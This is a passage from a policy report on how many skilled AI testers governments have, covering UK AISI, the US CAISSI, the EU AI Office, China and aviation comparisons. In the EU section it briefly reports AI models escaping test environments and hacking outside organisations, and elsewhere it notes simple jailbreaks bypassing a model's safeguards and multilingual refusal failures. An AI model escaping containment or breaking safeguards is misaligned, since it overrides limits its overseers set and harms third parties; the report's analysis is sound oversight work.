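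Drafting takes far more staff time. If Britain offered to write the first draft for each of the five committees and assigned four people full time to each, it would need 20 people, a fifth of a technical staff of 100. An IAEA draft takes between two and twelve months to write. The drafters would have to include some of the best testers, because those are the people who know why a token budget belongs in the clause. With a fifth of its technical staff drafting, an institute that tests about one model a month would have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

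Other demands on the same people are growing. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to the companies for independent evaluation of their models. He told the Liaison Committee that independent experts might work inside the developers, which would take more staff away from London. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. For example, they say AISI should not become a research funder, though it already has a grants programme of more than £15 million.

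The headcount also overstates how many people Britain could nominate. AISI hires technical staff of almost any nationality, which has helped it recruit, and an American leads its red team. Britain could nominate a foreign citizen, but that would be awkward on a committee where members speak for their countries, especially if the nominee's own country also had a delegate. The highest level of security clearance usually requires ten years' residence in Britain, so some of the best testers can't see the most secret work on weapons. Fewer than a hundred people could speak for Britain, understand the tests and read the classified evidence, and AISI doesn't publish the exact number.

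## How much does the United States government hold?

The American government's main centre for testing frontier AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. In 2025, private investment in American AI averaged $10 million every 18 minutes.

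The United States has most of the leading AI developers but spends little on checking them, and a strong industry doesn't guarantee staff for a public testing body. The centre has an office in downtown San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and anyone qualified to work there could earn far more nearby. The government also has many experts on hacking, weapons and measurement in other agencies.

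### One centre, three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST is a measurement agency whose scientists keep atomic clocks and write widely used guidance on computer security. It doesn't license or inspect anyone. The institute was therefore well placed to learn testing from NIST's scientists, but it couldn't make companies cooperate. In 2024 it worked with the British institute to test models before their release, and it helped host the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco.

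In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relaunched the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, which still apply under the centre's latest name, CAISSI, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

The centre's mission has changed more than its methods. It still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also looks for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and tracks how far behind China is. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds a diplomatic role, which is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international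 standards. A CAISSI delegate could therefore be the best-informed person on a committee and still have instructions to keep the standard's requirements to a minimum.

### What the money buys

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, raised the total to about $15 million a year in those years. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the loan period has now ended unless it has been extended.

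NIST doesn't appear to publish a headcount for the centre. Its careers page lists six teams, described only as small, so the budget is the best guide to the centre's size.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 what it would cost the centre to do everything the Action Plan asks, dividing the work into four groups of tasks. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to cover benefits and other running costs. The result is about $350,000 per technical employee. The last column below is each group's cost divided by $350,000, which assumes that all the money goes on staff.

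| Task | Annual cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and 10 per cent for other overheads. On top of that, it adds 10 per cent for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. This brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million. IFP's published figure for an "equipped" centre is up to $84 million, so its full spreadsheet probably includes a few more items. Such a centre would employ roughly 165 to 175 people.

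IFP also priced a "limited" centre, which could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and send a small team to international standards bodies, at $26 million. At the same percentages, that would pay for about 57 people, about 50 of them technical. The present $10 million pays for about 22 people, and the loan would have raised that to about 33.

These figures estimate how many staff the money could pay for. The real number could be larger, because other agencies may lend people and universities may pay some guest researchers. It could also be smaller because, as IFP admits, a flat rate understates the cost of senior researchers. Even so, the estimates would have to be very far off for the centre to match AISI.

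Pay can't explain most of that difference. The top of the general federal pay scale is almost identical to AISI's maximum of £145,000, and Britain has hired over a hundred people at or below that level. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the federal limit, and senior researchers five times or more. That makes recruitment hard in both countries, but Britain has budgeted for many more posts. AISI also takes technical staff of almost any nationality, while CAISI requires American citizenship.

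IFP says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That looks too high, because the federal government spends about four times as much as the British government, which would put the figure nearer $350 million.

### Does anyone defend the present size?

Hardly anyone, including the administration, thinks the centre has enough resources. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more elsewhere, and he wants to bring them in for short "tours of duty". The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million, very close to IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre. The request predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from the spring whose hacking ability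 caught much of the government unprepared.

In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

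The administration mainly argues for dividing the work so that developers do most of it, while a small federal centre coordinates other agencies and concentrates on national security. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, though the administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply. IFP's own plan gives this division some support. It assigns few people to testing general abilities, because industry already does that well, and it expects other agencies to help write the tests on weapons.

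Even a coordinating centre needs staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had earlier invited AI experts to register their interest in working there, in federal jobs or as guest researchers. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. By 30 September, ten weeks after Kratsios spoke about recruitment, the careers page listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time". The page gives no reason, but the uncertain budget for the fiscal year that began the next day may be one. In October Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

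### Leadership and independence

The centre has lost two directors this year. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, took the job in April and was out within days. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months, and NIST confirmed his resignation on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The centre formally reports to the NIST director, but two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

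Around the same time, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to lead it. Their backgrounds are in law and business, and the force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The force could still give the centre's work a route to the president.

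Supporters of the new arrangement expect that, and perhaps a larger budget too. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan technical experts to make these decisions.

Britain's institute, AISI, also sits inside a government department and answers to ministers, so closeness to politicians doesn't by itself disqualify a testing body. But AISI's directors signed a blunt public letter about the limits of current safety methods, and nothing comparable has come from the American acting director, who already has another agency to run. American AI testers need to be able to keep their advice separate from the government's decisions, as the Atomic Energy Commission's experts did when it overruled them on the reactor near Detroit.

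### Has the centre stopped publishing?

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST's own pages support a narrower claim. These are the centre's main publications since the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| May | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai |
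| 23 July | Joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai |
| Between 17 September and early December | Practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing |
| By early December | Draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the first of these. The July dates come from the reports themselves, by NIST (2026) and its British partner. The September date comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff. NIST lists the last two items in order but without dates, so it isn't clear whether the incident practices came out before or after the Associated Press report.

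When Congress started asking, the centre had published nothing on a new model for a few weeks. That gap lasted eight weeks, about as long as the one between May and July. The next gap has been longer. By early December, NIST's list showed no assessment of a particular model since 17 September, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models in that time.

All four models in the table are Chinese. The Action Plan directs NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. According to a March briefing by NIST (2026), the centre's agreements with American developers provide for confidential sharing of results. A foreign delegate can therefore read the centre's assessment of Kimi K3 in some detail, but would have to rely on an American colleague's account of the newest Claude or GPT. This is a bigger obstacle for an international committee than a missed month or two,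 because the committee's rules would apply to American models above all.

### What the published work shows about skill

The Kimi K3 report is good evidence that the remaining staff are competent. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their assessment a week after the release.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step imitation company network, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so a rule banning models that can complete the attack more than 20 per cent of the time couldn't be applied on this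 evidence.

The second test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

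The centre also combines results from many tests on one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks (odds of 3 to 7), a model 200 points stronger has about 3.2 times those odds and would solve about 58 per cent. A scale like this lets a committee compare models that took different tests, provided that it also considers the uncertainty. Kimi K3 has a wider uncertainty range than the others because its score rests on a single test.

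The government centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic's researchers published theirs. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a government team did not need a company's permission to examine it.

### Experts outside the centre

NIST had about 3,400 employees in January 2025, and roughly as many guest researchers, students and postdoctoral scientists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Most do not work on AI. The most relevant part is the Information Technology Laboratory, whose budget is more than twice the $84 million that IFP wants for the centre. The laboratory studies how to measure AI systems, and it wrote a guide on the statistics of AI tests with the centre's staff.

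The laboratory has kept producing drafts while the centre's leadership changed. On 7 August it asked for comments on NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a general evaluation method. Another draft, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), was open for comment until 25 September. It draws on experience of protecting supercomputers, which would be useful to a committee on the theft of model weights.

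NIST also has experience developing standards. In a pilot project, it writes early texts called "zero drafts", revises them using outside comments, and hands them to the private bodies that issue standards. The first two cover testing and the documentation of models and datasets. AISI has much less of this experience. An American team could draw both testers and standards drafters from NIST.

The centre chairs a taskforce on dangerous AI abilities called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members are the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Together they have more nuclear weapons designers, government hackers and biologists who study dangerous pathogens than almost any other government. These people know what an attacker needs to succeed, but fewer of them would have experience of elicitation.

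The connections between agencies don't always work well. According to IFP, the agency responsible for defending power grids and other critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release, even though the agency belongs to the taskforce.

The government can also call on research centres that it funds but outside organisations run. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, builds and studies AI systems for the Defense Department. The nonprofit MITRE runs a cybersecurity centre for NIST. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories, have large AI programmes, mostly aimed at scientific discovery.

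The Federation of American Scientists says that none of these does the broad testing of frontier models that NIST needs, and it proposes a new National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department. A federal agency must show that existing centres can't do the job before it sets up a new one of this kind, so the federation has a reason to stress what they lack. The idea is sound in principle, since the NRC already uses national laboratories in this way. The new laboratory could pay more than the civil service does, but recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

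No agency publishes a count of the federal employees who understand frontier models, and the intelligence agencies wouldn't take part in one. The earlier illustration, which asks each state for 30 part-time people, gives some idea of the strain. The American government could find twenty of them many times over. The other ten, who need hands-on experience with models, would be nearly half of a 22-person centre, though at a day a week each they would take up only about two full-time jobs' worth of its staff time.

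Writing the drafts would take much more. Four people working full time on a single draft would be nearly a fifth of the centre's staff, about the same share that AISI would need to draft for all five committees.

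## How is expertise spread across the other states?

Unlike AISI and the American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the European Union's AI Office has had a legal right to examine developers' models since 2 August 2026. It has far fewer people to do this than AISI has.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office opened in 2024 inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit had 36 staff.

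Two units, the safety unit and one for regulation and compliance, enforce the rules on AI models. Together they have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The other half of the office does different work, such as supporting research in AI and robotics.

More people are coming, though the reports disagree about when. Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people, while Politis says the Commission expects about 40 new posts during 2027. These are probably the same posts, and they would bring the two units to about 110. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

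The office has missed a hiring target before. In 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but Virkkunen later put the number at "more than 140". Some of those who left joined AISI in London, so part of Britain's expertise came from the EU office.

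高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, goes through the office's new powers article by article. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a company to fix a problem (Article 93) and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Article 101). It can also make a company withdraw a model.

The powers took effect within weeks of two embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

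The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It needs lawyers and engineers to read the replies, and people with experience of elicitation to evaluate models. The AI Act allows it to appoint outside experts for evaluations. It also has a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

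AISI still tends to see models earlier. Developers give it access before release, while the AI Office's rights apply to models that a company puts on the European market. In April Anthropic gave AISI its Mythos model for safety testing, and no other government body outside the United States had it at that point, according to The Star. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. Companies can withdraw AISI's early access but can't refuse the AI Office, though its access may come too late to influence a release.

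Committee work would be a heavy load for a unit this size. In the earlier illustration, a state with a seat on all five committees needed the equivalent of a little over six full-time staff, about a sixth of a 36-person unit. The unit would probably have to advise more than one delegation, because few of the EU's 27 governments have much expertise of their own. Naming an office takes much less work than staffing one, yet by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight governments had told the Commission which national authority would be the single point of contact for enforcing the AI Act.

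### The other national institutes

The international network of institutes has ten members. Besides Britain, the United States and the EU, they are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to the AI Security Institute. India has an institute but isn't a member. The table covers the main institutes and includes Britain and the United States for comparison.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Tests unreleased models? |
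|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Yes, by agreement with developers |
| United States: CAISSI | Unknown (the budget would pay for about 22, after overheads, contracts and computing) | $10 million a year | Yes, by agreement with developers |
| EU: AI Office | Over 140, about half of them enforcing the rules | €46.5 million in 2025 | Unknown, but it can demand access to models on the EU market |
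| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | S$50 million for its host centre, announced in 2022 | Unknown |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | CA$50 million over five years | Unknown |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
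| France: INESIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Unknown |

The EU budget figure comes from Transformer, and the Canadian one from Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The national figures are mostly what governments promised when they set the institutes up, so they may not match what the institutes have now.

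Canada's institute gets CA$10 million a year, roughly US$7 million. That would pay for about 15 people, using the same method that gave about 22 for CAISSI's $10 million. Some of the money funds research through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, so the institute probably has fewer than 15 testers.

Several of these bodies are made up of existing staff under a new name. Singapore's institute is a university research centre, South Korea's belongs to a state electronics laboratory, and France's INESIA coordinates existing agencies, including the national cyber security agency. This is an inexpensive and sensible way to begin, but it makes headcounts hard to interpret, even where they are published. For example, INESIA might or might not count a French cryptographer who spends one day a month on language models.

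The smaller institutes can still offer a committee expertise in languages other than English. Members of the network have jointly tested how well models' safeguards hold up in languages from Japanese to Kiswahili. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a tester who speaks only English won't find out. A committee without people who speak other languages could easily write a rule that developers can satisfy by testing only in English.

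No Latin American country belongs to the network, and Kenya is its only African member. Shortly before the network's first meeting, LaRivee (2024) wrote in *AI safety concerns transcend borders* that the network leaned heavily towards richer Western countries and should reach out to Africa and Latin America. Its membership has not changed in the two years since.

### China

China has more frontier AI expertise than any country except the United States, but most of it is outside the agencies that have power over AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. The people who know most about testing models tend to have no authority over them, and the agencies with authority mostly can't evaluate a frontier model themselves.

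| | Who knows how to test models | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| China | Research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, and the police and state security ministries |
| United States | CAISSI, and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories for nuclear risks | The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department's export-control officials and several White House offices |

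China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that appeared in February 2025. The association doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. It also trains its own language models, so some of China's publicly funded researchers have experience of training models that AISI's staff lack.

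In China, companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, and developers of large language models must pass a security assessment. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law requiring approval before a release. But the agency deals with online information, public opinion and data, so a model could meet all its requirements and still be very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

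Chinese officials know about such risks. In September 2025 a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team issued a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers loss of control over AI and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity. People who can write that document could sit on a standards committee.

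It is less clear who would speak for China there. The foreign ministry normally represents the country, but Asia Society says the ministry lacks the technical capacity to assess models and depends on outside experts, particularly at Tsinghua University. The Beijing Academy has some of the best candidates, but it is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. An American delegate might therefore need legal advice before discussing unpublished test methods with its staff.

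The US and China held their first official talks about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. The channel didn't survive the change of American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on its reliance on general diplomats and officials instead of institutions that understood the models, but a new administration might have dropped a channel staffed by engineers too.

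The gap also matters less for drafting standards than for carrying them out. The split between Germany's environment ministry and GRS, its technical support organisation, works because the ministry routinely consults GRS and GRS knows its advice will reach the person who decides. China and the United States both have an equivalent of GRS, but neither has settled who must consult it or when.

The American nuclear laboratories come closest to a working arrangement. Since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, and the two have built filters that other developers can copy. The agency owns the secrets, runs the tests and can tell the company what it found. As far as Asia Society can tell, China's testing bodies have no similar relationship with the country's security agencies.

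### Most states have no such body

By a rough count, 37 states have an AI safety institute or a share in one. Nine, including France, belong to the network individually, the EU's membership covers its 26 other member states, and the remaining two are China and India. That leaves about 156 of the United Nations' 193 members with neither, although some may have started a body that these lists miss.

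Some governments without an institute of their own want international oversight. Finland and Norway, neither of which has its own seat in the network, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries and the EU support it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Governments that can't test models themselves have a particular reason to want someone trustworthy to do it.

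Computing power is concentrated too. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI, leaving about 160 without one. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. In the same year Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. These figures are more than a year old, and the number of host countries has probably grown as companies have built more data centres.

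A country can form a view on a safety standard without having a data centre. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but a single server with eight good chips can run many of the models that anyone can download, and a ministry can rent that server from abroad by the hour. For most of the 160 countries, having no one who knows how to use a data centre is a bigger obstacle than not having one.

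### What aviation manages with

ICAO has measured uneven expertise for a quarter of a century. Its auditors check how well a state oversees aviation safety by working through a long list of questions, 790 in the edition they used until recently. Questions about things that a country doesn't do, such as designing aircraft, don't count. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{questions the state satisfies}}{\text{questions that apply to it}} \times 100$$

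The world average score at the end of 2024 was 68.7 per cent, the score a state would get for satisfying 412 of 600 applicable questions.

One group of questions covers qualified technical staff. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives these averages for that group, using results from 159 states:

| Region | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern and southern Africa | 31.3 | 59.8 |
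| Western and central Africa | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Middle East | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| Asia and Pacific | 47.6 | 57.1 |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 54.0 | 64.4 |
| South America | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| World | 48.5 | 63.2 |

This part of the audit improved more than any other over the decade. The gap between the best and worst regions fell from 25 points to 10, mainly because eastern and southern Africa nearly doubled its score.

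The scores measure whether a state sets minimum qualifications for its technical staff, trains them and keeps records of the training, but not how many inspectors it has. Other findings on staffing are worse. About 45 per cent of states don't make sure their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, partly because airlines and manufacturers pay more. Only 40 per cent have a proper training programme for the inspectors who check whether aircraft are fit to fly.

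The latest results look much the same. In July 2026 ICAO reported that the overall average score reached 69 per cent in 2025 and that a shortage of qualified technical staff was still among the greatest weaknesses. It didn't give a separate score for staff. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that auditors identified 2,862 findings against states that year and closed 985.

Flying is still one of the safest ways to travel, even though nearly half of the world's governments can't properly staff their own inspectorates. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, ten fewer than the year before. Four were fatal, compared with ten in 2024, although deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. ICAO's audits aren't the only reason for this safety record, since aircraft and training have improved as well.

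I think this is mainly because the hardest technical work happens in a few places. An airline in Malawi flies aircraft that American, European or Brazilian engineers have already certified, and those aircraft are just as airworthy in Malawi. Malawi's inspectors have to check the maintenance records and the crew's licences, which is a smaller job. ICAO's scoring allows for this by leaving out the questions on aircraft design for countries that don't design aircraft.

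A frontier model is similar in one way, since the same model answers questions in Malawi and in California. But when Malawi accepts an American certificate, it relies on an authority with decades of published accident records. No AI safety institute is more than about three years old, and none certifies anything.

### What uneven knowledge does inside a committee

Suppose a committee is drafting a rule on models that can hack. It agrees to use AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company and to require extra safeguards for any model that completes more than a certain number of steps on average, but it still has to choose that number.

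In July's joint assessment, China's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. Suppose Britain proposed a limit of 12 steps, China 20 and the United States 30. Kimi K3 and the American models would both exceed a limit of 12, only the American models would exceed 20, and neither would exceed 30.

Each delegation can give a technical reason for its number. The British delegate says that 12 steps is enough to do real damage to a poorly protected company. The Chinese delegate says that a model isn't a serious danger until it can reach the parts of the network that matter. The American delegate says that the simulation has no defenders, so anything short of full control tells you very little. Any of them could be right. A delegate who has a good AI tester to consult at home can ask how the results change with a larger token budget, or which steps a real attacker would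 find hardest, but one whose best-informed colleague works in radio licensing can see only that each number suits the country proposing it.

A committee member who cannot assess a proposed limit herself will probably vote with whichever country she trusts, which is reasonable. But that trust may have little to do with testing and may come instead from a defence treaty, a trade deal or twenty years of dealing with the same diplomats. If most members are in her position, the technical limit in the standard will depend on which country has more friends on the committee, not on technical judgement.

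Agreement between experts can be misleading. The British and American institutes published the same scores for Kimi K3 after a joint assessment on a simulation that AISI built, so the scores are not two independent opinions. Institutes that run their tests on AISI's software, Inspect, could also all share a mistake.

The middling institutes could help a great deal by repeating the test, even if they can't draft the rule. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Singapore, Canada or Japan could do this without a developer's permission, provided AISI shared the simulation. If three governments with different interests also got 17 steps, a delegate who can't run the test would have a much better reason to believe the number. Repeating tests would be a better use of a 15-person institute than trying to become a small AISI.

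Distrust between the United States and China, the two largest holders of expertise, would make all of this harder. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it, and AISI's testers would presumably agree. But Asia Society points out that in Washington a request for access can look like an attempt to obtain American technology. A delegate from a third country who heard China ask for access and the United States refuse could not easily tell whether the disagreement was scientific or commercial.

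### Can the others share, borrow or wait?

The most promising option for states with few experts is to share a delegate, as a group of Nordic and Baltic states does on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission. ICAO's new study group on the future of its audits has members from 13 states, including Senegal and Kazakhstan, and from three regional bodies. One is the Eastern Caribbean's joint aviation authority, whose member countries could hardly spare a specialist each. An AI committee with a few shared seats for Africa, Latin America and the smaller Asian countries would need only a handful of good people to give many more governments a voice.

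A state can also rely on an ally. The EU's smaller members will probably rely on the AI Office, and Canada has an agreement with Britain. This costs little and works as long as the state and its ally want roughly the same things. But CAISI has a brief to resist burdensome regulation, so a government that follows the American delegate takes on that position along with the technical advice. A competent ally can also be wrong, as other countries' regulators found after relying on the American certification of the 737 MAX.

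A state that borrows expertise still needs staff of its own. ICAO lets a state delegate inspections to another state or a regional body, but warns that the state remains responsible for safety and needs enough staff to deal with that body and use its results. For AI, that might mean one official who can read a test report from London and notice that it doesn't cover the languages spoken in their country.

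A state's remaining option is to skip the drafting and take part only at the approval stage. Most states do this with nuclear standards, on which they get 120 days to comment. ICAO's members can also notify it that their own rules differ from a standard they can't or won't follow, so they don't have to judge every clause before agreeing to the whole.

But a state does have to understand the clause at some point, and ICAO's audits show that many struggle with this. Just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for finding and reporting differences between their own rules and ICAO's. A third have trouble amending their regulations in time when the standards change. Copying another country's regulations helps, but 35 per cent of the states that do this have no proper process for keeping the copy up to date. ICAO attributes much of this to a shortage of qualified people.

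Aviation standards change slowly enough for a country to catch up. A limit on AI models' hacking ability might need revising every few months, so a government that adopted last spring's version would have a rule designed for older models. Waiting until the end of the process therefore suits rules that rarely need revising, such as a duty to report incidents, much better than rules that include a capability score.

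Giving each of the 156 states without an institute one or two people who could read a draft critically would take between 156 and 312 people. They would need a few months with professional model testers, but they wouldn't need to have trained a model or seen an unreleased one. Nearly all of those testers work for the developers or for a handful of governments that are already short of them.

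## Do government institutes depend on the companies for their people?

Almost everyone who has trained a frontier model learned how at a developer. A government that wants such people has to hire them from the companies, borrow them, or train its own. Public argument about this tends to lump together five different ties:

- former company employees whom an institute hires outright
- secondees, whose employers lend them and expect them back
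- contractors who do a particular task
- company money or resources that go into public programmes
- government staff who leave for the companies

A safeguard that works for one kind of tie to a company can be useless for another. Selling shares removes a former employee's financial interest, but it does little about a secondee who will return to her company job next year.

### Former company employees

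AISI has taken its directors mainly from the public service and its technical leaders mainly from developers and universities. The table draws on accounts by AISI and the Cabinet Office, and on two news reports, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The entry for Geoffrey Irving also draws on his *Why I joined AISI*.

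| Person | Post at AISI | Earlier work | Latest known move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor | Still chair |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | Civil servant | Promoted within the parent department |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government adviser and start-up founder | Still director |
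| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, then joint director | Ten years in government departments | Still joint director |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led the governance team at OpenAI | Vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Left the post by November 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford University and Google DeepMind | In post in June 2026 |

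A minister looking for someone to draft a standard would turn first to the last three people in the table, all of whom have worked for a developer. AISI says its other technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofits but doesn't give the proportions, so outsiders can't tell what share came from developers.

The American institute also hired this way at first. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, became its head of AI safety in 2024.

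A former employee can bias a standard toward their old company without being dishonest. Someone who spent five years at OpenAI may compare models by perplexity out of habit, while someone from Anthropic may prefer broad capability scores. Each would draft a clause that suits one company's existing tests. The easiest remedy is to draw the drafting team from several developers, because a former Anthropic tester will quickly spot a clause that describes OpenAI's normal practice.

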